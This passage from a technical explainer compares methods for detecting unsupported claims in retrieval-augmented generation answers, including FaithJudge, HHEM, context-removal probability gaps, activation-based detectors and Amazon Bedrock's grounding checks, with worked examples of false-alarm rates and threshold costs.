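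Tamber and colleagues compared FaithBench with three datasets that were not selected this way. AggreFact contains summaries by models older than ChatGPT, and the TofuEval part contains summaries of meetings. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent for whole summaries.

| Detector | AggreFact | RAGTruth summaries | TofuEval | FaithBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6 | 64.4 | 69.4 | 52.6 | 65.8 |
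| Bespoke-MiniCheck, a trained detector with 7 billion parameters | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 55.7 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o with the best of three prompts | 80.4 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 62.5 | 77.4 |

No method averaged above 78%. HHEM did well for its size, beating several larger trained detectors, but it was clearly better on the older models' summaries than on the newer models'. This fits Sardana's concern that trained detectors learn from the mistakes of particular models, and later models may make different ones.

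Splitting the summaries into claims raised HHEM's score on FaithBench from 52.6% to 66.7% but lowered it on AggreFact from 76.6% to 73.2%. GPT-4o averaged 73.0% with the Ragas prompt, lower than when it judged whole summaries with its best prompt. Es and colleagues' finding that claim-by-claim checking works better therefore doesn't hold for every model and dataset.

### FaithJudge

Tamber and colleagues tried to improve the leaderboard by giving an LLM judge examples of human judgement. Their method, FaithJudge, relies on the leaderboard reusing the same texts. Annotators mark the errors in several models' summaries of an article. When a new model summarises that article, the judge receives the earlier summaries with the annotators' marks and explanations, and decides whether the new summary contains a hallucination.

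The researchers tested this on FaithBench, where each article has ten annotated summaries. They hid the annotations for one summary, gave the judge the other nine as examples, and compared its verdict with the hidden annotations. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy was 84.0%, compared with at most 68.8% without those nine examples.

The judge caught 322 of the 396 summaries with clear hallucinations (81%) and wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 that were fully consistent with their source (13%). It was much less predictable on summaries whose only additions were true or harmless, flagging 34 of 84 (40%).

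FaithJudge's ranking of the ten models was also closer to the annotators' ranking than the HHEM leaderboard's was. Of the 45 possible pairs of models, FaithJudge put six in the opposite order from the annotators, compared with 16 for the leaderboard.

The hallucination rates still depended heavily on the judge. Tamber and colleagues gave three judges annotated examples and the same 511 responses by Gemini 2.0 Flash, which included answers to questions, summaries and descriptions. Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged hallucinations in 31 of its own responses (6%), o3-mini in 52 (10%) and Llama 4 Maverick in 71 (14%). The rankings changed less, with all three judges placing Llama 4 Maverick last of the three models and one judge ordering Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini differently from the other two.

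FaithJudge suits leaderboards better than live monitoring. A live system retrieves a new combination of passages for most questions, so nobody has annotated other answers to the same question from the same passages.

### Detectors on six RAG applications

The tests of HHEM described so far used summaries. Sardana compared five detectors on question answering, using six datasets that represent different RAG applications. The detectors were HHEM, Lynx, Prometheus (a language model trained to grade responses), GPT-4o mini prompted to give a rating from 1 to 5, and the Trustworthy Language Model (TLM). TLM combines a model's assessment of an answer with the probabilities the model assigned to the answer's words and the consistency of several answers to the same prompt.

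Sardana measured how consistently each detector gave incorrect answers lower scores than correct ones. The results depended on the subject:

- On two sets of questions about company finances, TLM and GPT-4o mini did best. One of these sets requires calculations from several figures in a report.
- On medical research abstracts, Prometheus and TLM were very effective. On articles about Covid-19, TLM came first, followed by Prometheus and GPT-4o mini.
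- On passages that require counting or sorting, only TLM and GPT-4o mini were of much use.
- On simplified explanations of difficult topics, no detector did very well. One faulty answer placed nitrogen-fixing bacteria on the roots of "corn and wheat", although the context mentioned only leguminous plants.

HHEM was not among the top two on any of the six datasets. Some detectors did little better than chance on some datasets, so Sardana advises operators to consider their own subject when choosing a detector. Sardana left Lynx out of the comparisons on four of the six datasets because its training data overlapped with them.

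TLM was among the top two on all six, but it is a product of Cleanlab, and Sardana and Mueller (2025) published the same comparison on Cleanlab's website. The comparison also counted incorrect answers rather than unsupported ones, which puts HHEM at a disadvantage because it scores only whether the source supports the answer.

The labels in these datasets are another source of uncertainty. Sardana excluded two of HaluBench's six parts, HaluEval and RAGTruth, after finding widespread annotation errors in them. Those two parts make up over 70% of HaluBench. Ravi and colleagues had asked experts to check 50 examples from each of the remaining four and found 94% agreement.

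### How far people agree

All these accuracy figures compare a detector with human labels, but people often disagree about whether a text supports a statement. *MEMERAG* (Cruz Blandón, Talur and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of RAG answers in five languages, began with a pilot in which three annotators judged ten English answers sentence by sentence. Their agreement was only 0.45, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, even after the researchers had simplified the labels.

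The researchers studied the disagreements and rewrote the guidelines. Annotators now followed a flow chart of questions. They first chose between "supported", "not supported" and "challenging to determine", then picked a number to give a more specific reason. The numbers replaced the names of the error types, which annotators had interpreted differently. Agreement rose to 0.81, though some of the improvement may have come from practice, since there were further rounds of calibration in between. In the finished dataset, agreement was between 0.84 and 0.93 depending on the language, but the researchers measured it on only ten answers per language.

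The guidelines helped LLM judges too. When Cruz Blandón and colleagues added them to the prompt, GPT-4o mini's balanced accuracy rose from 59.7% to 71.6%, and that of Qwen 2.5, an open model, from 66.7% to 72.6%. Part of a judge's apparent unreliability therefore comes from not having a definition of "supported". An operator can correct this with little effort by writing one and giving the same text to the annotators and the judge.

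Even specialists still disagree to some extent. In FaithBench's first round, when annotators worked alone, agreement on some batches was as low as 0. After they discussed their differences, agreement reached 0.749 for clearly faithful or clearly unfaithful summaries, and 0.582 when doubtful cases were included.

Long contexts make checking harder. Chen and colleagues trained 18 annotators over two rounds and found that each was right only about 77% of the time, so they collected up to six labels for each sentence and used the majority. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right about 75% of the time on the same dataset. That is close to the figure for a single trained annotator, though the model judged whole answers and the annotators judged sentences.

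Having a language model label the test set saves this labour, but the results can be very misleading. Chen and colleagues tested an LLM judge that had been given three examples of difficult cases. Its F1 was 0.929 against labels from a language model, but only 0.692 against the human labels. The judge and the labelling model presumably made many of the same mistakes, which the first test counted as correct.

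### Why most flags can be false alarms

Even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if few answers are faulty. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, 50 of which contain an unsupported claim, and the detector catches 80% of the faulty answers but wrongly flags 10% of the others. Of the 135 answers it flags, 95 would be false alarms.

- It flags 40 of the 50 faulty answers and misses 10.
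- It also flags 95 of the 950 faithful answers.
- Of its 135 flags, 40 are right, which is 30%.

This detector would look much better on a test set where half of the answers are faulty, as in most parts of HaluBench. The table shows how the same detector does on 1,000 answers as the share of faulty ones changes.

| Faulty answers | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
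| 500 (50%) | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 50 (5%) | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 10 (1%) | 8 | 99 | 7% |

The invented rates of 80% and 10% are close to FaithJudge's 81% and 13% on FaithBench. If 50 of 1,000 answers were faulty, FaithJudge would, at those rates, correctly flag about 41 of them and raise about 126 false alarms. FaithBench contains unusually difficult cases, so the false-alarm rate might be lower on ordinary answers.

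The figures are no better on RAGTruth, which was not selected for difficulty. Chen and colleagues' judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, caught 86% of the faulty RAGTruth answers, and 48% of the answers it flagged were faulty. These figures and its overall accuracy imply that it wrongly flagged about 20% of the faithful answers. If only 5% of answers were faulty, fewer than one in five of its flags would be right.

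A detector with these error rates can still save a lot of work. In the invented example, someone who reads the 135 flagged answers finds 40 of the 50 faulty ones, whereas 135 answers picked at random would contain about seven. Of the 865 answers that pass, 1.2% are faulty, compared with 5% before the check. But if the operator blocked every flagged answer automatically, it would withhold 95 faithful answers from customers along with the 40 faulty ones.

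Adjusting the cut-off can reduce one kind of error but increases the other. Lowering HHEM's cut-off from 0.5 to 0.3, for example, would produce fewer false alarms and more misses. The best setting depends on how much harm each error does, which is different for a shop and a hospital. A judge that answers only Yes or No has no cut-off to adjust.

The share of answers that a detector flags is also a poor estimate of the share that are faulty. In the example it flags 13.5% when only 5% are faulty. If *f* is the share flagged, *r* the share of faulty answers that the detector catches and *a* the share of faithful answers that it wrongly flags, the true share of faulty answers *p* is

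p = (f − a) / (r − a)

Here that gives (0.135 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.05. An operator can estimate *r* and *a* by having people label a sample of answers, but the result is sensitive to small mistakes. If the operator put the false-alarm rate at 12% instead of 10%, the estimate would fall from 5% to 2.2%.

The rates on Vectara's leaderboard are also shares of flagged summaries. Gemini 3 Pro's 13.6% is close to the 13.5% in the example, but its true rate wasn't necessarily 5%. HHEM flagged only 3.3% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's summaries, so it can't have wrongly flagged 10% of that model's faithful ones. HHEM's false-alarm rate may be higher for models that rephrase or infer more, but people would have to label a sample of each model's summaries to find out.

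## The context-removal test: whether the answer depended on the retrieved text

Ragas, RT4CHART and HHEM compare a finished answer with the retrieved text, which shows whether the two agree but not where the answer came from. Suppose the online shop's assistant answers "30 days" from model memory, and the retrieved policy page also gives 30 days. The answer passes every support check. If the shop later cuts the limit to 14 days, the assistant may keep telling customers "30 days" until a check flags the error. An operator who knew the assistant was ignoring the page could fix the problem earlier.

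One way to look for this problem is to take the retrieved text away and measure how much less likely the answer becomes.

### Correct and faithful citations

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between correct and faithful citations. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement. It is faithful if the document also influenced what the model wrote. This definition of faithfulness is stricter than one that requires only support.

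In their example, a user asks for the capital of Germany and the system retrieves two documents. Document 1 contains the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin", and document 2 is about Berlin's night-life. The model answers "Berlin" and adds a citation. There are three possibilities:

- The model takes the answer from document 1 and cites document 1. The citation is correct and faithful.
- The model answers from memory, finds that document 1 agrees, and cites it. The citation is correct but unfaithful.
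- The model answers from memory and cites document 2 because the word "Berlin" appears there. The citation is incorrect and unfaithful.

The first two produce exactly the same output, so nobody can tell them apart by reading the answer and the documents.

Wallat and colleagues looked for unfaithful citations in Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents. They took a short phrase that the model had supported with a citation, added it to the end of a different document, and asked the question again. For example, the model had correctly named Carl Weathers as the actor who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. The researchers added "Carl Weathers" to a text about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, and the model then cited that text too.

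| Document that received the phrase | Reruns in which the phrase reappeared | Reruns that cited the altered document for it |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved for an unrelated question | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Judged relevant by the model but not cited | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Cited for a different statement | 525 | 290 (55%) |

Wallat and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful. The 57% is the share of altered documents that the model cited, after the researchers had discarded reruns in which the phrase did not reappear. With those included, the model cited the altered document in 39% of all 702 reruns of that kind. In the *Rocky* example, the model also kept its two original citations, which may have been faithful. The results do show that the model attaches some citations by matching words.

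Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a much smaller Qwen model and counted every rerun. When they added four words from a claim to a retrieved passage that the model had not cited for it, the model cited that passage for the claim in 14.0% of cases on Natural Questions and 2.9% on RAGTruth. They point out that the passage does contain the added words, so a model told to answer only from the passages could be following its instructions when it cites them. van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined the internals of a Llama model and found that it relies heavily on shallow cues when deciding whether to cite, such as whether the same name appears in both the claim and the passage.

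### How the test works

*Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (Bouke, 2026) tests, without using citations, whether an answer depended on the retrieved text. Earlier researchers had compared the probability of a whole summary or answer with and without its source. Bouke makes this comparison for each sentence.

The test relies on the fact that a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. It can therefore process an answer that already exists and report how likely each token was, without writing anything new. The model that does this is the scorer, and it need not be the model that wrote the answer. The procedure has four steps:

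1. Give the scorer the question, the retrieved context and the answer. Record the probability of each token in the answer, given everything before it.
2. Do the same with the question and the answer but no context.
3. For each token, subtract the logarithm of the second probability from the logarithm of the first. Average these differences over each sentence to get its gap.
4. Flag the sentences whose gap is below a chosen cut-off.

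For a sentence *y* with |*y*| tokens, where *c* is the context and ∅ means no context, the formula is

gap(y) = (1/|y|) × Σₜ [log p(yₜ | y₍<t₎, c) − log p(yₜ | y₍<t₎, ∅)]

Here yₜ is the token at position *t* and y₍<t₎ is the part of the answer before it. Both runs include the question. A large gap means the context made the sentence much more likely, which Bouke takes as a sign that the context supports it. A gap near zero means the scorer rated the sentence about equally likely without the context.

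Suppose the shop's assistant answers, "You have 30 days. Postage is free." The retrieved page gives the 30-day limit but doesn't mention postage. To keep the arithmetic simple, we treat each word as one token and assume that removing the page changes the probability of only one word in each sentence.

| Sentence | Word affected | Probability with the page | Probability without it | Difference in logs | Gap |
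|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You have 30 days. | 30 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.20 | 2.20 / 4 = 0.55 |
| Postage is free. | free | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.22 / 3 = 0.07 |

With a cut-off of 0.2, the test passes the first sentence and flags the second, as it should.

Bouke also removes one chunk of the context at a time and reports the chunk whose removal lowers a sentence's probability most. This gives a reviewer a passage to read first. Three annotators checked 120 supported sentences and found that the reported chunk fully supported 58% of them and at least partly supported 82.5%.

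### Comparison with trained detectors

Bouke tested the method on three datasets with human or existing benchmark labels: RAGTruth, the meeting summaries in TofuEval, and RAGBench, which contains short answers to questions. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen unsupported sentence as more suspicious than a randomly chosen supported one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The scorer and the LLM judge each had 14 billion parameters.

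| Method | RAGTruth | TofuEval | RAGBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap alone | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
| Gap plus other measurements, combined by a small trained classifier | 0.773 | 0.711 | 0.634 |
| AlignScore, a trained detector | 0.791 | 0.783 | 0.650 |
| MiniCheck, a trained detector | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| LLM judge | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |

The gap is therefore a real but fairly weak signal of support. Giving every sentence the gap of its whole answer, instead of measuring each sentence separately, lowered the AUC on RAGTruth from 0.745 to 0.690. The choice of scorer mattered less, since six scorers with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters had AUCs of 0.717 to 0.745 on the same dataset.

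With the smallest scorer, the test needed about one forty-seventh of the LLM judge's computation. But MiniCheck needed only about 1.7 times as much computation as that version, and had a higher AUC (0.831 compared with 0.717). The gap's main advantage is that it needs no separately trained detector and uses labelled examples only to choose the cut-off. An operator who already has a good detector would gain little, because adding Bouke's measurements to MiniCheck or the LLM judge did not improve either.

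### Where the test goes wrong

Removing the retrieved text barely changes the probability of a supported sentence if the scorer can predict the fact without it. In the Germany example, a scorer might give "Berlin" a probability of 0.99 with document 1 and 0.97 without it. The gap for the sentence "The capital is Berlin" would be only 0.005, so the test would flag the sentence even though document 1 fully supports it.

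Bouke suggests that this is why the test did worst on RAGBench, where models can often answer from memory, but it is probably only part of the reason. The trained detectors also did poorly there, even though they compare texts and don't depend on such a gap. RAGBench also had the longest contexts, and Bouke had to cut text from almost a quarter of its examples.

The opposite error occurs when a sentence depends on the context but misstates it. Suppose the shop's page allows 30 days for returns and 14 days for reporting damage, and the assistant writes, "Report damage within 30 days." If the page raises the probability of "30" from 0.10 to 0.40 because the number appears there, the gap is 0.28 and the sentence passes. A good scorer should often give the wrong number a low probability and so avoid this error. Bouke's combined classifier detected contradictions about as well as it detected added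 information, with AUCs of 0.777 and 0.770. But a sentence can also become more likely just because it shares a topic with the context.

Long sentences cause another problem, because the average includes many words that the context doesn't affect. If the "30" in the first example were in a 20-word sentence, the gap would fall from 0.55 to 0.11 and the test would flag a supported sentence.

None of Bouke's scorers had written the answers they scored. The gap therefore shows how much the context helped the scorer, but the model that wrote the answer may have used it differently. For example, a small scorer may need the context to predict a fact that the larger model wrote from memory.

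Using the same model for both jobs doesn't solve the problem. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested this on six open models of up to 14 billion parameters. They took a number or date that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. If the model gave the false value, it had used the passages, but if it repeated the original value, they classified the claim as coming from memory.

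Depending on the model, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims with a clear result came from memory. These rates are sensitive to the design of the experiment:

- When the researchers moved dates by two to five years, one Qwen model with 7 billion parameters kept the original value in 4.6% of cases. When they moved them by 120 to 200 years, it did so in 16.3%. A model that normally relies on the passages may reject a date that looks absurd.
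- In an earlier version, the researchers had forgotten to change the passages' titles. A model could read the original year in the title "2016 Summer Olympics", and the measured rates were roughly twice as high.

The four larger models attached citations to 89% to 100% of the claims that came from memory, about as often as to other claims. An automatic support check couldn't tell the claims from memory apart from the others. A better checker might have done so here, because the altered passages contradicted the claims from memory. The original passages would have agreed with those claims, so even a perfect support check would have passed them.

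Comparing the probabilities of the disputed number or date with and without the context worked better, identifying claims drawn from memory with an average AUC of 0.79. However, a small gap between the two probabilities mostly showed that the model could have answered from memory, not that it had. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could produce the original value without any passages for 220 of its claims, but for 191 of those it followed the altered passage when given one.

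The comparison was also too inaccurate to act on. Few claims came from memory, so more than half of the flags were false alarms even at the best cut-off.

### RAGLens and LatentAudit

Some newer methods read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token. These may contain signs of an unsupported claim that are hard to see in the text or token probabilities.

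*Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAGLens, which uses a sparse autoencoder. This second neural network translates activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to recognisable patterns. For example, one feature in a Llama model becomes active when an answer gives an unsupported number or time, such as "at the age of 34" when the context doesn't mention the person's age.

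RAGLens records the highest value each feature reaches during the answer. It selects the roughly 1,000 features that are most informative about the labels in a set of training examples, then uses a simple classifier to combine them into a score.

The researchers tested RAGLens on answers by two Llama 2 models. Its AUC was 0.84 and 0.90 on RAGTruth, compared with 0.73 and 0.75 for Ragas running on the same models. On another dataset, Dolly, it was 0.88 and 0.86. The models made the errors while trying to answer normally, and people labelled the errors. But RAGLens did not always transfer well to new material. After training on the news summaries in AggreFact, the version based on the smaller model scored only 0.53 on RAGTruth, which is close to guessing.

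*LatentAudit* (Yu, Xing and Han, 2026) averages the activations for the eight most distinctive tokens in an answer. A separate model turns the retrieved text into a vector, which LatentAudit converts to the same format. It then measures the distance between the two, giving more weight to differences in directions where the values normally vary little. It flags the answer if the distance exceeds a cut-off. The researchers used 200 labelled examples to set the conversion, the weights and the cut-off.

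On medical questions from PubMedQA, LatentAudit had an AUC of 0.942 with a Llama 3 model, almost as high as a GPT-4o judge's 0.948. LatentAudit took 0.77 milliseconds per answer, while the judge took about 5.3 seconds.

These figures are not comparable with those for RAGLens, because Yu, Xing and Han created the errors deliberately. For the main test, they replaced the retrieved text with text that contradicted the answer. For a harder test, they also paired answers with passages on a similar topic from the wrong source, or removed key evidence. Missing evidence was the hardest to detect. On questions that require facts from two documents, the AUC for distinguishing answers with missing evidence from supported answers was 0.855 with the Llama 3 model. Chen and colleagues' results on deliberate and natural errors suggest that LatentAudit could do considerably worse on the mistakes that models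 make on their own.

Both methods learn from labels for support, so a high score doesn't show that the model used the retrieved text.

### What access each method needs

| Method | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Context-removal test | Token probabilities for an existing answer, with and without the context |
| RAGLens | The model's activations, a sparse autoencoder made for that model, and labelled examples |
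| LatentAudit | The model's activations and a small set of labelled examples |

Anyone who runs an open model on their own computers can get the probabilities and activations. Sparse autoencoders are publicly available for several open models, but Xiong and colleagues had to train their own for other models.

Users of a closed model can usually see its text output but not its activations. Abbas and colleagues note that closed frontier models also don't provide the token probabilities needed for the comparison with and without context. Users therefore often can't run these methods, although the provider could.

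Customers can instead have an open model process the closed model's answers. Bouke's scorers work this way, and Xiong and colleagues successfully applied RAGLens to text by other models. Yu, Xing and Han suggest the same approach for LatentAudit. This can help find unsupported claims, but it can't show whether the closed model used the retrieved text, because the probabilities and activations come from the open model.

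A customer can test whether a closed model's answer depended on the retrieved text by changing a value in that text and asking the question again. Abbas and colleagues did this with open models, but the test can also be used with closed ones because it requires only the new answer. The model must generate each answer twice, and the test works only when the answer contains a value that the customer can change. Abbas and colleagues found such a value in roughly 70% of the answers in one dataset of factual questions, but in only 16.5% and 21.8% of those in two datasets of long explanations and lists. The method is therefore better suited to testing a sample of questions before release than to checking every live answer.

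## Amazon Bedrock: checking live answers against their sources

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, runs Bedrock, a service for building applications on language models. Bedrock offers two kinds of support check. A filter called the contextual grounding check can stop an answer before the user reads it. Separate evaluation tools use an LLM judge to score answers afterwards.

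### The contextual grounding check

According to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, the developer supplies three texts:

- the grounding source, usually the retrieved passages, with a limit of 100,000 characters (about 16,000 English words)
- the user's question, with a limit of 1,000 characters
- the answer, with a limit of 5,000 characters (about 800 words).

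The check returns a grounding score, which measures whether the source supports the answer, and a relevance score, which measures whether the answer addresses the question. In one of AWS's examples, the source gives the capitals of the UK and Japan, and the user asks for the capital of Japan. "The capital of Japan is London" would get a low grounding score. "The capital of UK is London" would get a low relevance score, even though it is true and the source supports it.

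An answer can repeat a number from its source and still be ungrounded. In another example, a bank's list of fees gives 23.99% as the charge for paying a credit card bill late. A customer asks about the card's transaction charge, and the assistant answers 23.99%. AWS classifies this answer as ungrounded because the 23.99% in the source is the late payment charge.

The developer sets a minimum for each score, between 0 and 0.99. If both minimums are 0.7, an answer that scores 0.95 for grounding and 0.65 for relevance fails. Bedrock then replaces it with a fixed message the developer wrote. The developer can instead set Bedrock to report the failure but still give the user the answer.

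The check supports summarising, paraphrasing and question answering, and comes in two versions. Classic, the default, lowers the grounding score for anything the source doesn't state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrases, and doesn't support conversational uses. Standard supports conversational uses and answers that reason from the source. AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* recommends Standard if strict grounding blocks too many valid responses.

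The two versions can give the same answer different scores, so AWS advises developers to retest their thresholds before switching. A developer can also switch by accident, because Bedrock returns a Standard guardrail to Classic if an update leaves out the version setting. The number of blocked answers may then rise even though the assistant hasn't changed.

### Choosing a threshold

The score reflects the checker's confidence, so a threshold of 0.7 doesn't mean that the source must support 70% of the claims. An operator has to test each threshold on labelled answers to find out how many errors it lets through.

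Suppose a shop runs the check for a while without blocking any answers. People then label 1,000 of the answers and find an unsupported claim in 50. If the shop turned on blocking, staff would handle each blocked question at a cost of €2. Each faulty answer that reaches a customer costs the shop an average of €20 in refunds and complaints. The figures in this table are invented.

| Grounding threshold | Faulty answers blocked | Faulty answers missed | Good answers blocked | Total cost |
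|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 50 | 0 | €1,000 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 25 | 19 | €588 |
| 0.7 | 38 | 12 | 76 | €468 |
| 0.85 | 45 | 5 | 190 | €570 |

At a threshold of 0.7, for example, staff handle 114 blocked questions for €228, and the 12 missed errors cost €240. This threshold has the lowest total cost of the three, even though two thirds of the answers it blocks are good.

Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.85 would block 121 more answers, seven of them faulty, at an extra cost of €242. That is worthwhile only if a missed error costs more than about €35. For a bank whose missed errors cost €100 each, the total costs at the three thresholds would be €2,588, €1,428 and €970, so 0.85 would be the best.

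The relevance threshold blocks some good answers too, so the operator should test both thresholds together. For conversational and reasoning uses of the Standard version, AWS suggests starting at 0.7 for both.

### The evaluation job and its two kinds of correctness

A Bedrock evaluation job scores the answers to a batch of up to 1,000 prompts. According to AWS's *Creating a prompt dataset for retrieve-and-generate RAG evaluation jobs*, Bedrock can generate the answers itself, or the developer can upload existing answers with their questions and retrieved passages. An LLM judge then grades each answer on the metrics the developer chose.

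For faithfulness, the judge compares the answer with the passages and chooses one of five levels, from "none is present in context" to "all is present in the context". Under the prompt in AWS's *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5*, the judge must ignore untruthful statements and consider only whether the information is in the passages or can easily be inferred from them by common sense. An answer that draws such an inference could therefore fail the Classic grounding check and still get the top faithfulness rating in the evaluation job.

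Unlike Ragas, this metric has no separate count of supported claims. An answer with four supported claims about a painkiller and one wrong dose would probably get the second-highest level, "most is present in the context".

Correctness has two prompts. If the developer supplies a gold answer, the judge must rely on it alone and accept any answer that agrees with it, even an untruthful one. If there is no gold answer, the judge receives the retrieved passages. This second prompt asks whether the response is correct and includes an instruction to answer the question "based on the following passages", but AWS describes it as judging correctness from general knowledge. The prompt doesn't specify what the judge should do if the passages contradict that knowledge. AWS's *Amazon Nova Micro*, which lists the prompts for a different judge model, has the same description and instruction.

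Without a gold answer, the result is therefore partly a support check and partly the judge's own opinion. If the online shop's assistant answers "60 days" from the old returns page, comparing that with a gold answer of "30 days" shows the error. Without the gold answer, the judge has only the old page to check against and would probably call "60 days" correct. It might even mark down the correct answer, "30 days", because it contradicts the page.

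Bedrock calls the score "Correctness" whether or not the judge has verified answers to compare against. AWS's *Use metrics to understand RAG system performance* defines correctness as how accurate the responses are in answering questions. A score of 0.9 could therefore mean that the responses agree with verified answers or that they agree with out-of-date pages, so anyone who reports the score should state whether the judge had verified answers.

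The same problem can affect comparisons between tests and live traffic. *Evaluate any agent framework with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Evaluations*, an article by AWS engineers reposted by HKU SPACE, describes a service for evaluating agents, which are systems that carry out a task in several steps and can use tools such as search. The engineers consider test and live scores directly comparable if the agent's behaviour is stable. But their sample test supplies expected answers, which live traffic doesn't have. If the correctness metric uses those answers in the test, its test and live scores measure different things.

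### Blocking every answer or scoring a sample

AWS made this service, AgentCore Evaluations, generally available on 31 March 2026 (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Evaluations is now generally available*, 2026). It can score a sample of live sessions from their logs, while the grounding check can examine every answer before the user sees it.

| | Blocking every answer | Scoring a sample afterwards |
|---|---|---|
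| Delay | The user waits for the check | The user doesn't wait |
| Cost | One check for every answer | One judgement per metric for each sampled answer or session |
| False alarm | The user loses a good answer | A reviewer may spend time on a good answer |
| Faulty answer that the check catches | The user sees the fixed message | The user has already read the answer |

According to AWS's *Create online evaluation*, operators can sample from 0.01% to 100% of sessions, with a default of 10%. In the Python example, a sampling rate of 1.0 means 1%, so a developer who reads it as 100% would evaluate a hundredth of the intended sessions.

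With the default setting, a shop that handles 1,000 one-question sessions a day would score about 100 of them. If 50 of the 1,000 answers are faulty, the sample will miss about 45 of them. Sampling is more useful for noticing a change in the share of answers flagged, although small samples vary a lot. If the judge would flag 11% of all answers, a daily sample of 100 would usually contain between 5 and 17 flags, and a weekly sample of 700 would usually show a share between 9% and 13%. An increase to 20% would show clearly within a week, but an increase to 12% would not.

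Blocking doesn't work as well when the assistant streams its answer, showing the user each part as the model writes it. The relevance check accepts the whole answer if any part is relevant, so it can't reject an answer until it has processed the last part. AWS warns that a user may receive an irrelevant answer before Bedrock marks it as irrelevant. To prevent this, an operator has to hold the answer back until the check is complete, which makes the user wait.

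Blocking makes most sense when a single wrong answer can do serious harm and the user can get help elsewhere, such as from a member of staff. A shop that mainly wants to know whether last week's update made its assistant worse can check a sample of answers. It could also run the grounding check on every answer without blocking any, which gives complete coverage but costs as much as blocking.

### What the log must contain

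A check on stored answers needs the same information that the model had when it wrote them:

- **The exact passages.** A link or a file name isn't enough, because the document may change. If the log of a February answer contains only the address of the returns page, a check in April will compare "60 days" with the new limit of 30 and flag an answer that was faithful when the assistant gave it.
- **The conversation.** A customer says they bought shoes on 3 March, and the assistant replies that they can return them until 2 April. The policy page gives the 30 days, but only the customer's message gives the date of purchase.
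- **Tool results.** If the assistant looks up an order and says that the parcel left on Tuesday, only the result from the order database can support this.
- **Later retrievals.** An assistant that searches again after reading the first results may take its answer entirely from the second search.

The log should also show who supplied each text. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, has a *Faithfulness Evaluator* that judges the latest answer against the conversation history. If the assistant wrongly said earlier that postage was free, a judge might accept that message as support when the assistant repeats the claim.

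AgentCore Evaluations reads three kinds of record: the user's request with the final answer, each model call, and each tool call. It does not read separate retrieval records, according to the AWS engineers' article in HKU SPACE, so the evaluator has access to the retrieved passages only if they also appear in a tool's result or in the messages sent to the model.

Some gaps in the records are easy to notice because the evaluation fails. In an older configuration, AgentCore stores message text separately from the other records, and response-quality metrics return an error if the operator connects only one of the two logs. Evaluations most often fail because AgentCore suspends the agent's program before the program has sent all its records. But if only some of the passages are missing, a judge can still produce a normal-looking score.

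### How an incomplete log hid a result

Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026), in *MuninAI*, ran into this problem while testing a research assistant that answers questions from a group's collection of scientific papers. They compared two set-ups on 199 questions. In the first, the model received five retrieved documents and answered immediately. In the second, an agent could search repeatedly and read whole papers. A small trained detector, MiniCheck, then measured the share of each answer's claims that the retrieved text supported.

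At first the agent's average score was 0.010 to 0.023 higher than the simpler set-up's, which is practically no difference. The researchers found the same in three runs covering two models. But their logging program used an old list of retrieval tools that left out two newer ones, a search tool and the tool for reading papers in full. When the agent took a claim from text that one of these tools returned, the detector couldn't find the support and counted the claim as unsupported.

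The researchers corrected the list and ran the questions again:

| Model | Five documents | Agent | Average difference on the same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 0.290 | 0.627 | 0.336 |
| Qwen3.8 | 0.282 | 0.540 | 0.258 |

Repeating the experiment had not exposed the mistake, because every run had the same gap in its log. Comparing the results with accuracy might have exposed it. With Qwen3.8, the agent answered 87% of the questions correctly, compared with 21% for the simpler set-up. When one system is much more accurate but its answers appear no better supported, the log is worth checking.

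MiniCheck compared each claim with one passage at a time, so the corrected scores give no credit for claims that needed two passages together. Fischer and colleagues therefore regard these scores as minimums. They also argue that the agent's larger body of text, 26 to 38 passages, didn't inflate the comparison, because they scored each set-up against its own passages. But more passages give a detector more chances to accept a claim by mistake. If it wrongly accepted an unsupported claim 1% of the time for each passage, and these errors were independent, it would accept about 5% of such claims with five passages and 26% with 30. This may account for some of the measured improvement.

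### Agents that search many times

The agent in this study used tools seven to nine times per question on average. It also has a research mode that finds about 100 papers, reads 25 to 30 of them in full and calls the model about 35 times. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) also describes agents that often take dozens of steps for one request.

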